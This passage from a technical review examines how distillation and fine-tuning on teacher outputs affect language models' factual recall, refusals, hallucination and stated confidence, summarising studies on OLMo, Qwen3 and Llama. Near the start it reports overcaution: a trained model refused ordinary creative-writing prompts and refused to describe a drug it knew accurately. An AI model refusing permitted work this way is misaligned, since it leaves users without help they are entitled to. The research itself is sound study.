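The filtered model had the best F1 on all three tests, scoring between 68.7 and 69.9. F1 combines the two reported figures, and a model that declined every question would score 66.7, since half its refusals would be right and it would miss no unanswerable question. The original model scored below that on two of the tests. The filtered model's lead is modest evidence of better judgement because F1 gives so little weight to needless refusals. On FalseQA, the share of questions the filtered model handled correctly fell slightly, from 72.6% to 70.8%.

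The original model declined about half of the unanswerable questions in UnknownBench, but only 4 of 500 biography requests. An evaluator who tested it only on UnknownBench might conclude that it readily declines when it lacks knowledge.

Some needless refusals came from the training data. The rewriter turned 7 answers into refusals although the filter had removed nothing from them. In one of these cases, the user wrote that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten pizza. The rewriter also turned another 107 answers into refusals after the filter had removed a quarter of their knowledge claims or fewer. The trained model refused 30 of 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of following instructions, and most of those prompts were requests for jokes, poems or other creative writing. It also refused to describe the drug Lovenox, although the original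 model had made 21 claims about it, all correct.

### From human authors to teacher models

The main experiment does not test distillation, because people wrote the Open Assistant answers. The problem it examines can arise whenever the author of the answers knows more than the model being trained, whether that author is a person or a larger model. Still, it would be better to see the effect with answers from teacher models.

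Becker and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on the much larger Tülu 3 collection, in which language models wrote a large part of the answers. That model refused one biography, and 34.4% of its claims were supported, close to the result after training on human-written answers. The two collections differ in size, subject and style, so the comparison shows only that training on a large, partly model-written data set does not remove the problem.

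The same test on the published OLMo 3 checkpoints is more informative, because stronger models wrote most of the answers used in its first round of SFT. OLMo 3 refused to answer about 9 of the 500 people after SFT, 200 after preference training and 229 at the end of training. Moon likewise found that OLMo 3 abstained more after preference training. Applying Recall Rewrite to the OLMo 3 base model with only the Open Assistant data led to 120 refusals.

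To isolate what the writer of the training text knows, Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write biographies both from memory and with retrieved documents. The biographies written with documents were much more accurate, with a FActScore of 55.4 versus 39.1. They then fine-tuned the model on each set and tested it without documents.

| Model | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
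|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, documents over memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The teacher here is the student model with some documents, much like the expert in Gao's argument who can see information that the imitator cannot. Training on the more accurate answers produced the less accurate model. The gap after SFT is only 2.2 points on 183 people, too small to rely on by itself. Preference training, which rewarded the model for writing as it does when it has the documents, had a far larger effect.

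Lin and colleagues got a FActScore of 48.5 by training Llama 2 70B on its own answers and 44.7 by training it on human ones. Becker and colleagues found no such benefit for Qwen3-4B, as the FLAME row above shows. This may be because a 4-billion-parameter model gets more facts wrong in its own answers and then trains on those errors.

*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning a model on data from a teacher model with fine-tuning it on data it generated itself. The researchers wanted an assistant that answers questions about a Samsung television from passages of its manual. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B each wrote 416 questions and answers from the same 208 sections of the manual. GPT-4o corrected both sets, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B on each set.

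| Training data | FActScore, 50 questions | FActScore, 534 questions | Hallucinations in 100 rated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.8 | not reported | 13 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 91.2 | 89.6 | 9 |
| Written by Llama 3 8B | 92.1 | 88.8 | 7 |

None of the differences between the two students is significant. The imitation hypothesis would predict this, because the manual passage gives teacher and student the same facts. The result is not evidence against the hypothesis for questions answered from memory, and the test sets may have been too small to detect a modest difference. The self-trained model also had some help from the teacher, since GPT-4o corrected Llama's answers.

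Familiarity had a small effect. Lewis and colleagues built two more training sets, each half written by GPT-4o and half by Llama. One used examples that were relatively predictable for Llama, and the other used relatively surprising ones. Training on the predictable set gave a FActScore of 91.0, significantly higher than the 88.3 from the surprising set. Lewis and colleagues also judged FActScore unsuitable for "I don't know" replies and used it only on questions that the manual mostly answers, which avoids the problem with Becker and colleagues' headline figure.

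An alternative to deleting doubtful claims from a teacher's answers is to keep them and train the student to be less confident in them. Xu and colleagues did this with replies from DeepSeek-V3. Where the student already ranks the teacher's token first in a doubtful claim, they add a penalty of −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the student's probability for that token. They skip the penalty where it would push another token into first place. Their results are weak evidence about a student answering from memory, because their labels mark claims with weak support rather than claims the student cannot recall, and their question-answering tests supply retrieved passages.

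### What counts as known

All these methods depend on a judgement about what a model knows, and they draw the line in very different places. Gekhman and colleagues call a fact Unknown only if all 170 answers are wrong. Recall Rewrite requires fairly consistent answers. Suppose that each answer is right with a fixed chance, independently of the others, and that every wrong answer contradicts the claim. The two rules then treat the same fact as follows:

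| Chance that one answer is right | Counts as at least WeaklyKnown | Passes Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | almost never |
| 50% | always | 10% |
| 70% | always | 48% |
| 90% | always | 95% |

A fact that the model gets right once in a hundred tries would usually count as known under the first rule and almost never under the second. The thresholds within Recall Rewrite also make a large difference, with the share of claims that counted as known ranging from 54% to 85% across the five settings that Becker and colleagues tried. Stricter settings generally made the trained model more accurate but left fewer true claims in its training data.

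Whether a claim passed the filter also depended on how its questions were worded. One training answer said that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, and the five questions about this claim asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the base model's ten answers gave the right year, but three named the wrong city, so the claim failed. An almost identical claim in the same training answer passed because its questions gave the model more of a hint. Of the claims that the filter removed, 19% had no contradicting answers. They failed because too few answers matched the claim closely enough, in some cases because the base model had written "language model" where the claim said "large language model".

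Using several prompts reduces this problem. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts, the fine-tuned model could answer questions about more of the facts they had labelled Unknown. UNIT-cut uses token probability, which needs only one pass through the text but depends on how a claim is phrased and what comes before it.

The right threshold depends on how heavily errors should be penalized. Under the simple assumptions above, a fact has an even chance of passing Recall Rewrite when the model gets it right about 70% of the time. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, answering at that accuracy does no better than abstaining when a wrong answer loses 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. If the student's users mind errors less than that, a looser filter would keep more useful knowledge in the training data.

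## OLMo-2 students trained on a teacher's probabilities

Most of the students in the earlier cases learned from text that a stronger model had written. A student can also learn from a teacher's probabilities for each token of a text that someone else wrote, which pass on some of the teacher's uncertainty along with its answers. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compares small OLMo 2 models trained this way with models trained on the same text without a teacher. The teacher made the students much better at reasoning, but in the later stage of training they learned facts more slowly than the models without a teacher. The paper attributes this to the teacher's uncertainty, a different problem from the false confidence that the imitation hypothesis predicts.

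### Text targets and probability targets

Suppose a teacher completes "The bridge opened in" with a year, treated here as a single token, and gives 1887 a probability of 0.7, 1878 0.2 and 1881 0.1. If a developer samples a reply, the student trains on the one year it contains as if that year were certain. Over many replies the three years would appear in the right proportions, but an obscure bridge may come up only once in the training data. A student that trains on the teacher's probabilities gets all three each time the sentence comes up.

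Sampling settings can also hide the teacher's uncertainty. A teacher that always writes its most probable token will answer 1887 in every reply. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, it will answer 1887 in about 91% of replies.

Probabilities are harder to work with than text because the student needs the same vocabulary as the teacher and the probabilities take up a lot of space. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that storing all the probabilities for every token of their web text would take about 260 petabytes. When they kept only the 128 largest for each token, their students became worse at predicting text. Giving the actual next token 30% of the weight in the loss removed nearly all of the difference.

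That combination is the mixed loss, which He and colleagues also used. For a position where the text continues with token *y*, it is

$$\ell = (1-\alpha)\bigl[-\log p_S(y)\bigr] + \alpha\Bigl[-\sum_{a \in V} p_T(a)\log p_S(a)\Bigr]$$

up to a term that the student cannot change. The weight α sets how much the teacher counts. At α = 0 the student learns from the text alone, as in ordinary pretraining, and at α = 1 it learns only from the teacher.

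### The same text with and without a teacher

He and colleagues trained students with about one billion parameters at two stages. In the first, the student started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The second was mid-training, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the student started from an OLMo 2 checkpoint that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained on 60 billion more. Both stages used the same mixture of web pages, Wikipedia, academic papers, Stack Exchange posts, mathematics and instruction examples. The teachers were the finished OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

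Early in pretraining, a moderate teacher weight improved both reasoning and factual recall with every teacher used. In mid-training, reasoning still improved, but no setting of the mixed loss beat training on the text alone for recall. The table shows the results with α at 0.5. The reasoning column averages six tests, and the averages for the checkpoint and the distilled students are calculated from the published scores.

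| Student | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 52.5 | 21.0 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Text alone | 56.7 | 25.5 | 8.7 | 26.1 |
| Text and 7B teacher | 53.9 | 24.7 | 8.4 | 36.1 |
| Text and 13B teacher | 54.2 | 24.7 | 8.1 | 31.9 |

On TriviaQA, the student gained 4.2 points when trained on the text alone and 1.4 points when trained with the 7B teacher. The other gaps in recall were smaller, and the control's lead over the best distilled student was statistically significant only on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, 0.3 points is about 13 questions.

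The distilled student had better recall than its starting checkpoint on all three tests. Its shortfall appears only in comparison with the control, the student trained on text alone. Both students started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same amount of the same text, and only the loss function differed. DeepSeek's students have no such control. Their training added new text, a new style of answering and a teacher's knowledge all at once, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

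Some doubt remains despite the control, because He and colleagues report one result for each setting, and two training runs with the same settings would differ somewhat. Besides what the student already knows, the two stages also differ in peak learning rate, which was about a fifth as high in mid-training as in pretraining. But the same pattern appeared, with more noise, when they repeated the experiment with a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 student and different training data.

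MMLU, a multiple-choice test, would have given the opposite impression of what happened to the student's knowledge. The student with the 7B teacher scored 49.5 on it, and the control scored 43.6. The starting checkpoint had scored 26.9, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, so part of the gain may be skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

### How an unsure teacher slows learning

A training step raises the student's score for the correct token by an amount that depends on how far its probability is from the target. With text alone, the pull on the correct token is

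$$1 - p_S(y)$$

With the mixed loss, it becomes

$$(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,p_T(y) - p_S(y)$$

Suppose the text says that the bridge opened in 1887, the student gives that year a probability of 0.02, and α is 0.5.

| Teacher's probability for 1887 | Pull, text alone | Pull, mixed loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

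A teacher that gives the correct date a high probability hardly changes how strongly training pushes the student toward that date, whereas a teacher that gives it almost no probability halves the push. If the student already gives the correct date, 1887, a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the mixed loss even lowers the student's probability, although the text contains the right answer.

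To see which facts this affects, He and colleagues sorted the questions from the three recall tests into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer. Entropy measures how widely the teacher spreads its probability, so it is low when the teacher is sure. The OLMo 2 checkpoint, which had trained on text alone, ranked a correct first token highest for 67% of the facts in the group where the 7B teacher was surest and 5% in the group where the teacher was least sure.

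By mid-training, the student has already learned most of the easy facts, and the teacher is uncertain about most of those that remain. On the group of facts where the teacher was least certain, the mixed loss pushed the student towards the right answer about half as strongly as text alone did. The students trained with a teacher also fell furthest behind the control on these facts. Early in pretraining, when the student still had the easy facts to learn, the teacher helped with the two groups it was most certain about.

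The figure of one half comes largely from the settings. At α = 0.5, the text exerts half its usual pull toward the answer, and a teacher no surer of the answer than the student adds nothing. With the same teacher, α = 0.3 would leave 70% of the pull. He and colleagues found that the teacher contributes almost nothing on facts the student has yet to learn.

The teacher may not have learned many of these facts. The 7B teacher scored 75.8 on TriviaQA, far above the student, but only 10.6 on SimpleQA, where the student already scored 8.0. A stronger teacher might assign higher probability to the right answers and slow the student's learning less. But the 13B teacher did no better than the 7B one, and Busbridge and colleagues found that beyond a certain point a better teacher can produce a worse student.

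The temperature may have made the problem worse. He and colleagues set it to 2 in all their distillation runs, which flattens the probabilities. A teacher that assigns 90% to one year and 10% to another then trains the student towards 75% and 25%. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students in pretraining at a temperature of 1, so the mid-training experiment would be worth repeating at that setting.

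### Using the teacher only where it is sure

The teachers were much more confident on mathematics and instruction examples than on web pages and Wikipedia. He and colleagues therefore propose Switch Distillation, which uses the teacher only for the 20% of tokens in each batch where its entropy is lowest, meaning its predictions are most confident. The student learns from the text alone on the other 80%. For the 20%, they use reverse KL divergence, a loss that pushes the student to concentrate its probability on tokens the teacher considers likely.

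With the 7B teacher, the switch raised the reasoning average to 44.7, compared with 36.1 for the mixed loss and 26.1 for the control. It helped factual recall much less. The average over the three recall tests was 29.3 with the switch, 29.0 with the mixed loss and 30.3 with text alone, so about three quarters of the gap between the mixed loss and text alone remained.

Much of the remaining gap in recall came from the weighting. The method gives the two groups of tokens equal total weight, so each token in the teacher's group, which is a quarter the size of the other, counts four times as much. When He and colleagues weighted all tokens equally, recall rose by about one point, which closed the gap. Reasoning fell by 5.4 points but stayed far above the control. A developer who cares most about facts would probably prefer equal weighting of tokens.

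Selecting tokens by the teacher's confidence also worked better than selecting them by whether the teacher's top prediction matched the text. Selecting by match lowered average recall by 5.1 points, leaving it below the student's level before mid-training.

### The gap after post-training

He et al. then post-trained every student in the same way, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training and two rounds of reinforcement learning, but no further distillation. The table shows average recall over the three tests, calculated from the published scores.

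| Mid-training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| Text and 7B teacher | 29.0 | 27.4 |
| Text and 13B teacher | 29.0 | 28.4 |
| Switch, 7B teacher | 29.3 | 28.2 |
| Switch, 13B teacher | 29.3 | 28.9 |

The gap closed because the control forgot more, losing 2.8 points while the students with a teacher lost between 0.4 and 1.6. The teachers had already been through post-training, so their students may have had less left to change, but He and colleagues did not test this. The distilled students kept their lead in reasoning. The switch students also finished slightly ahead of the control on all three recall tests, though none of these leads over the best competing method was statistically significant.

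A developer who measured recall only after mid-training would therefore have overestimated the lasting loss of recall from distillation. The forgetting also depends on the training recipe. He and colleagues lowered the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning because that stage damaged factual knowledge most, so a developer who uses a higher rate could get a different ranking.

### Calibration with the full distribution and the top choice

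In one variant of the switch, He and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with its top choice. The student then scored 30.6 on recall, slightly above the control, but its reasoning average fell to 38.3. Discarding the teacher's uncertainty in this way can also severely damage calibration, as the appendix to *Distillation Scaling Laws* shows.

Busbridge and colleagues trained students with 198 million parameters on web text, using teachers of seven sizes. Some students learned from the teacher's full distribution and others only from its top choice at each position. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the researchers took the probability of the student's top token as its confidence and counted the token as correct if it matched the text.

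| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE, full distribution | Student's ECE, top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198M | 0.7% | 0.1% | 38.7% |
| 975M | 0.5% | 0.6% | 29.8% |
| 2.72B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 25.2% |
| 7.75B | 0.6% | 0.6% | 21.6% |

The top-choice students were overconfident. Suppose a certain kind of sentence continues with "river" 60% of the time and "canal" 40% of the time. A teacher that assigns these probabilities always has "river" as its top choice, so the student learns to give "river" a probability near 100% but is right only 60% of the time. With more training, the full-distribution students became better calibrated, while the top-choice students became worse calibrated because they learned the wrong target more thoroughly.

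Ordinary distillation on a teacher's text falls between the two. Sampling at a temperature of 1 produces tokens in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, but always taking the most probable token loses those proportions. Developers often sample at lower temperatures or keep only the best of several replies, and both practices move the data towards the top choice. Busbridge and colleagues did not test these intermediate cases. The study by He and colleagues used top choices only where the teacher was already nearly certain, which should do far less harm, but it did not measure calibration.

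An ECE of 0.6% is also weak evidence about facts, because it is measured on every token of ordinary web text, including commas and the second halves of words, and very few of these tokens answer a question. Even perfect token-level calibration does not prevent hallucination. A student with no information about when a bridge opened might give each of 50 years a probability of 2%. This is perfectly calibrated if each year is right 2% of the time, but the student has to pick one year when it answers, so it states a false date 98% of the time. Leo Gao's argument about imitation describes this case.

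### Smoothed distillation and summaries

In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a teacher's probabilities reduce hallucination. They argue that hard labels, which treat one token as certain and all others as impossible, make models overconfident and so more likely to hallucinate. They fine-tuned three students on Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, with and without a larger teacher from the same family. The students then summarised news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM. The scores below come from a model that checks whether the article supports the summary. The distilled students' scores are for the highest teacher weight tried.

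| Student | Teacher | CNN/Daily Mail, without → with teacher | XSUM, without → with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13B | 86.3 → 87.7 | 73.8 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70B | 93.5 → 93.8 | 79.2 → 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32B | 92.3 → 92.5 | 76.0 → 77.6 |

All six scores rose, but on CNN/Daily Mail the gains for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were smaller than the spread between runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. A second measure, which uses the model's attention patterns to detect hallucinated passages, fell in three of the six comparisons. The Llama 2 student, which gained most, also trained on answers its teacher generated, so its improvement may not be due to the probabilities alone.

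These tests measure faithfulness to a supplied text, not recall of facts, and one can improve while the other gets worse. The ChatGPT imitation models of 2023 became better at summarising news while their scores on Natural Questions fell. Nguyen and colleagues did not test questions answered from memory, so their results do not conflict with the slower factual learning that He and colleagues found.

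Their explanation also needs a qualification, because the teachers in *Distillation Scaling Laws* had an ECE below 1% even though they trained on hard labels, with only one next token at each position in the text. Different texts continue the same phrase in different ways, and a model that sees enough of them learns how often each continuation occurs. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the overconfidence in earlier studies to overfitting, which they avoided because their models rarely saw the same text twice. Fine-tuning on a small data set often repeats each example several times, so a teacher's probabilities could still help there.

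### Whether these students would decline

None of these three studies counted declined answers. He and colleagues report only the share of questions answered correctly, even for SimpleQA. Their finished switch student got 8.2% right with the 7B teacher, and the control got 7.5%. These figures would be the same whether the models answered nearly all of the remaining questions wrongly or declined half of them.

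The design would suit a test of abstention well. Web pages and encyclopedia articles seldom contain a question followed by an admission of ignorance, so the students must have learned to decline mainly in post-training, which was the same for all of them. If the finished models differed in how often they declined, mid-training would be the cause. A student that spreads its probability over many years when it has not learned a date may learn more easily when to decline. Reverse KL might instead make a student assign higher probability to all its answers, including its guesses.

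An evaluator could run the finished students on SimpleQA Verified with Haas and colleagues' grader and publish the correct, wrong and not-attempted counts for each. Calibration also needs a test on whole answers, for example by asking each question 100 times, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes. If the student trained with a teacher repeated its wrong answers more consistently than the control, the teacher would have made it more confident without making it more accurate.

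## Stated confidence after on-policy distillation

Asking a student model the same question 100 times shows how confident it is, but users normally get one answer, and the simplest guide to that answer's reliability is the confidence the model states with it. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) measured stated confidence in two small models before and after on-policy distillation. Both accuracy and confidence went up. Average confidence moved closer to accuracy in every setting, although the paper concludes that distillation makes overconfidence worse. A more serious problem appeared in one setting, where the model came to state almost the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

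### A teacher that has seen the solution

The teacher here is the student itself, or a slowly updated copy, rather than a larger model, and its prompt contains extra material that varies by method. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes one method that uses a reference solution and another that uses feedback from running the student's answer. Zhang and colleagues tested self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which adds an expert demonstration to the teacher's prompt, and self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which samples several answers from the student, checks them, and adds a correct one to the teacher's prompt.

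The student receives only the question and generates its reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token, including the digits of the confidence.

Suppose a student model solves a certain kind of chemistry problem 4 times out of 10 without help. Its teacher is the same model with the worked solution in its prompt, which solves the problem every time and can correctly state a confidence of 1.0. If the student copies that confidence, it will be wrong 6 times out of 10 while stating 1.0. The student may well learn some chemistry from the teacher, but the teacher's confidence was based on a solution that no user will supply.

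Write μ(*x*) for the student's chance of answering question *x* correctly on its own, and μ_T(*x*, *z*) for the teacher's chance when it also has material *z*. The student never sees *z*, so the best it can do is to predict the average of μ_T over the materials that might have come with the question. If *z* were as likely to mislead as its natural frequency implies, that average would be the student's own success rate:

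$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(x,z)\mid x\bigr] = \mu(x)$$

But developers choose *z* because it helps, so the average is higher than μ(*x*). A student that learns this average is overconfident by the difference, which is 0.6 in the chemistry example. A user needs μ(*x*), which is 0.4 in that example.

Zhang and colleagues' argument assumes that the teacher favours confidence numbers near 1 whatever the student wrote. The teacher could behave differently, because during training it reads the student's answer before scoring the student's confidence. If it compared that answer with the solution, it could favour a low number after a wrong answer, and over many answers the numbers it favoured would average out to the student's own success rate. The assumption is likely to hold with their SDFT prompt, because the demonstration ends with a confidence of 1.0.

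### The overconfidence gap, the Brier score and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the study also reports the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. A badly calibrated model can have a gap of zero if its overconfidence on some answers cancels out its underconfidence on others.

The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and result, so lower is better. For a confidence of 0.9, the squared gap is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Unlike ECE, the score also improves when a model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. As a baseline, a model with accuracy *a* that always states a confidence of *a* has a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). A model that scores worse than this would do better by stating its average accuracy for every answer.

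For discrimination, Zhang and colleagues use strict pairwise ranking, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC, the usual measure, adds half a point for each tie:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A model that always states 1.0 has an AUROC of 0.5 but a strict ranking of 0, so the strict ranking makes the collapse easier to see. However, the strict ranking can rise without the confidence becoming more informative. Adding a tiny random amount to every confidence would break the ties and raise that model's strict ranking from 0 to about 0.5. It would be better to publish both AUROC and the strict ranking.

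### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

The two models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3 7B Instruct, answered multiple-choice chemistry questions with four options and handled requests that required choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs. The table shows each model before and after SDFT.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0% → 49.1% | 0.897 → 0.972 | 0.587 → 0.481 | 0.587 → 0.486 | 0.307 → 0.387 |
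| Qwen3-8B, tools | 64.7% → 67.6% | 0.971 → 0.996 | 0.324 → 0.320 | 0.324 → 0.321 | 0.396 → 0.085 |
| OLMo 3, science | 33.8% → 45.2% | 0.831 → 0.882 | 0.493 → 0.430 | 0.492 → 0.429 | 0.488 → 0.397 |
| OLMo 3, tools | 54.4% → 67.6% | 0.911 → 0.981 | 0.367 → 0.305 | 0.367 → 0.304 | 0.351 → 0.503 |

Distillation raised stated confidence every time, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed in all four rows and in all four settings with SDPO. By the paper's own measure, the models were less overconfident afterwards, although Zhang and colleagues write that distillation widened the gap. The largest change was on science questions, where SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 80.6% and reduced its gap from 0.587 to 0.129.

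A lower ECE isn't necessarily good news, because ECE can fall without any change in how a model expresses doubt. If a model always states a confidence of 1.0, its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team also tested on the science questions, had a mean confidence of 1.000, an accuracy of 57.6%, and an ECE and Brier score of 0.424 each. Teaching such a model more chemistry would lower its ECE even if it still stated 1.0 for every answer.

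Qwen3-8B was nearly in this position on tool use after SDFT. Its ECE improved very slightly, while its ranking score fell from 0.396 to 0.085. The published accuracies suggest that the test had only 68 requests, and that the distilled model got 46 right and 22 wrong. It would score about 0.085 if every right answer had a confidence of 1.0 and only two of the wrong answers had lower confidence. In that case, someone who checked every answer below full confidence would catch those two errors and miss the other twenty. The gain in accuracy amounts to two more right answers, and the change in ECE is not meaningful with so few requests.

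The collapse was not typical. Ranking improved in two of the four SDFT settings and in all four SDPO settings, while ECE fell in all eight. So ECE can fall whether confidence has become more informative or almost useless. Reporting accuracy alongside ECE shows how much of the drop in ECE could come from answering more questions correctly, and a discrimination measure shows whether confidence still helps a user decide which answers to check.

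Doubt can appear in a model's reasoning as well as in a number at the end of its reply. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) tested Qwen3, OLMo and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics. It found that self-distillation can also suppress expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning.

### Replacing the number the student copies

Zhang and colleagues' remedy keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer and changes only the stated confidence. For each training question, they sample eight answers from the student and use the fraction that are correct as the target confidence, so three correct answers give a target of 0.375. They replace the stated confidence with this target in both the student's reply and the material shown to the teacher, then train as before. The reasoning comes before the confidence, so the teacher's guidance on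 the reasoning hardly changes. They repeat the sampling during training because the student's success rate improves.

A success rate estimated from eight samples is rough, with a standard error of about 0.18 if the true rate is 50%. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so the errors should largely cancel over many similar questions. With four samples or fewer, the trained model stayed overconfident.

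| Method with the remedy | Accuracy | Gap | ECE | Brier | Brier if it always stated its accuracy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT, Qwen3-8B, science | 50.0% | −0.118 | 0.266 | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.599 |
| SDFT, Qwen3-8B, tools | 70.6% | −0.007 | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.208 | 0.555 |
| SDFT, OLMo 3, science | 44.8% | 0.081 | 0.176 | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.568 |
| SDFT, OLMo 3, tools | 72.1% | 0.170 | 0.177 | 0.186 | 0.201 | 0.580 |
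| SDPO, Qwen3-8B, science | 80.3% | −0.033 | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.158 | 0.669 |
| SDPO, Qwen3-8B, tools | 70.9% | −0.057 | 0.133 | 0.164 | 0.206 | 0.573 |
| SDPO, OLMo 3, science | 64.0% | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.654 |
| SDPO, OLMo 3, tools | 67.6% | 0.110 | 0.180 | 0.197 | 0.219 | 0.562 |

Adding the remedy to a method lowered ECE and the Brier score and improved ranking in every row, and accuracy never dropped by more than half a point. For example, when asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24, both versions of the model added inputs that the tool did not need. The ordinary SDFT model stated a confidence of 1.00 in its wrong call, while the model with the remedy stated 0.10.

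Stated confidence is still far from reliable after SDFT. Qwen3-8B became underconfident on science, with an average stated confidence of 0.382 and an accuracy of 50.0%. On tool use, its average confidence almost matches its accuracy, but its ECE is 0.228, so large errors in both directions must be cancelling out. In three of the four SDFT rows, the model would have had a better Brier score by stating its average accuracy every time. The SDPO models all beat that baseline.

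Underconfidence may be a particular risk for very small students. The team reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the remedy was about 58% accurate but stated a confidence of roughly 0.3. That confidence is nearly 30 points too low, though the team describes it as faithful to the model's limits. A system that used it to decide when to call a larger model would do so far too often.

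Reinforcement learning can also train stated confidence. RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the reward, gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.143 on science, nearly the same as the 0.141 from the remedy with SDPO. But RLCR's accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 80.3% for the remedy with SDPO. Part of that difference is unrelated to confidence, since plain SDPO was also 6 points more accurate than plain reinforcement learning. For OLMo 3 on science, RLCR had a slightly lower ECE than the remedy.

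Zhang and colleagues argue that the student learns a general skill of judging how likely it is to be right, but their tests on a new subject give this little support. When they trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and tested it on science, the remedy reduced ECE from 0.599 to 0.358, but ranking was 0.348 with it and 0.353 without. The model stated lower confidence but was no better at telling which of its answers were wrong. A model trained with the remedy on science and tested on tool use stated an average confidence of 0.954 and got 64.7% right, so it was nearly as overconfident there as before any training.

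The remedy did help when Qwen3-8B trained on science and then tool use. Ordinary SDFT left the model with a ranking of 0.000 on tool use and no more correct answers than the original model. With the remedy, the ranking was 0.510.

### Success rates as targets for factual questions

These tasks depend on reasoning and tool use more than on recalling facts. In one of the chemistry questions, the model has to choose which of four molecules is a reactant in making a given product, and the tool-use prompts include the documentation for each tool. All the prompts require an answer, so the study has no count of abstentions. Two other studies fine-tuned models on their own answers to test whether the same targets work for names and dates.

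Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence, using 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The target confidence ranged from 5% to 95%, depending on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. Cacioli had planned in advance to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so as not to teach it false answers, but this lowered the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy by 7.6 points. The filter had removed nearly every example with a low target, so the model learned to output 95% for every question. A teacher with the solution in its prompt creates the same problem, because it also provides no examples of doubt.

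Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change that was not in the original plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. When the targets were shuffled among the questions, it stayed at chance, so the model had learned from the numbers and not just from their format. But the trained model used only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |
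| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |

The model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its ECE is about 0.18. The model had answered each training question ten times, and on 85% of the questions it was either always right or always wrong, so most of its confidence targets were at the top or bottom of the scale. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Wrong answers in the training data may have caused some of this drop, but accuracy fell just as much with the filtered version, which had none.

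The student's success rate may not be the best training label, even if it is the right thing to predict. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares it with the estimate from a probe, which uses Qwen3-14B's internal state just before it answers to predict the chance that the answer will be right. The researchers fitted the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They then had the model answer training questions 20 times each, replaced the confidence in each reply with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited replies.

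The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on factual questions from other datasets. Models trained on measured success rates were less well calibrated, even though success rates were the more accurate labels. The paper's explanation is that a success rate partly reflects things absent from the model's internal state at the time, which a student can only memorise, while a label taken from the internal state contains only what the student has some way to work out.

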